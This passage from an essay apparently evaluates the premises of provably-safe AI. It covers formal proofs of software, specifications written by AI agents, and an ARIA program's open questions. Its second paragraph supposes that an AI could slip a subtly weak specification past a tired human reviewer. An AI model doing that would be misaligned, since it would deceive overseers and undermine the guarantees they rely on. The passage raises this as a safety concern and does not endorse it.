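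These proofs concern conventional software, so they have no bearing on the fourth premise. Nobody has turned a large language model into code that a proof could cover. The proofs also provide little evidence about world models. Engineers can describe a program's surroundings, which are a processor and its inputs, almost completely, but this doesn't show that anyone can do the same for a city street or a living cell. ARIA's retreat from gatekeepers suggests that political agreement on the worldwide hardware standard has become less likely since 2023.

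The division of labor in the third premise has proved less clean than Tegmark and Omohundro described. An AI agent wrote even the specifications for the Signal proofs, under human guidance. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and is funding tools that help people examine them. An AI cannot get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could write a slightly weak specification that a tired reviewer misses. The help people can safely take from AI in writing specifications therefore depends on how reliable the AI already is, which is why Ammann lists how well AI alignment methods will keep working as one of the program's open questions.
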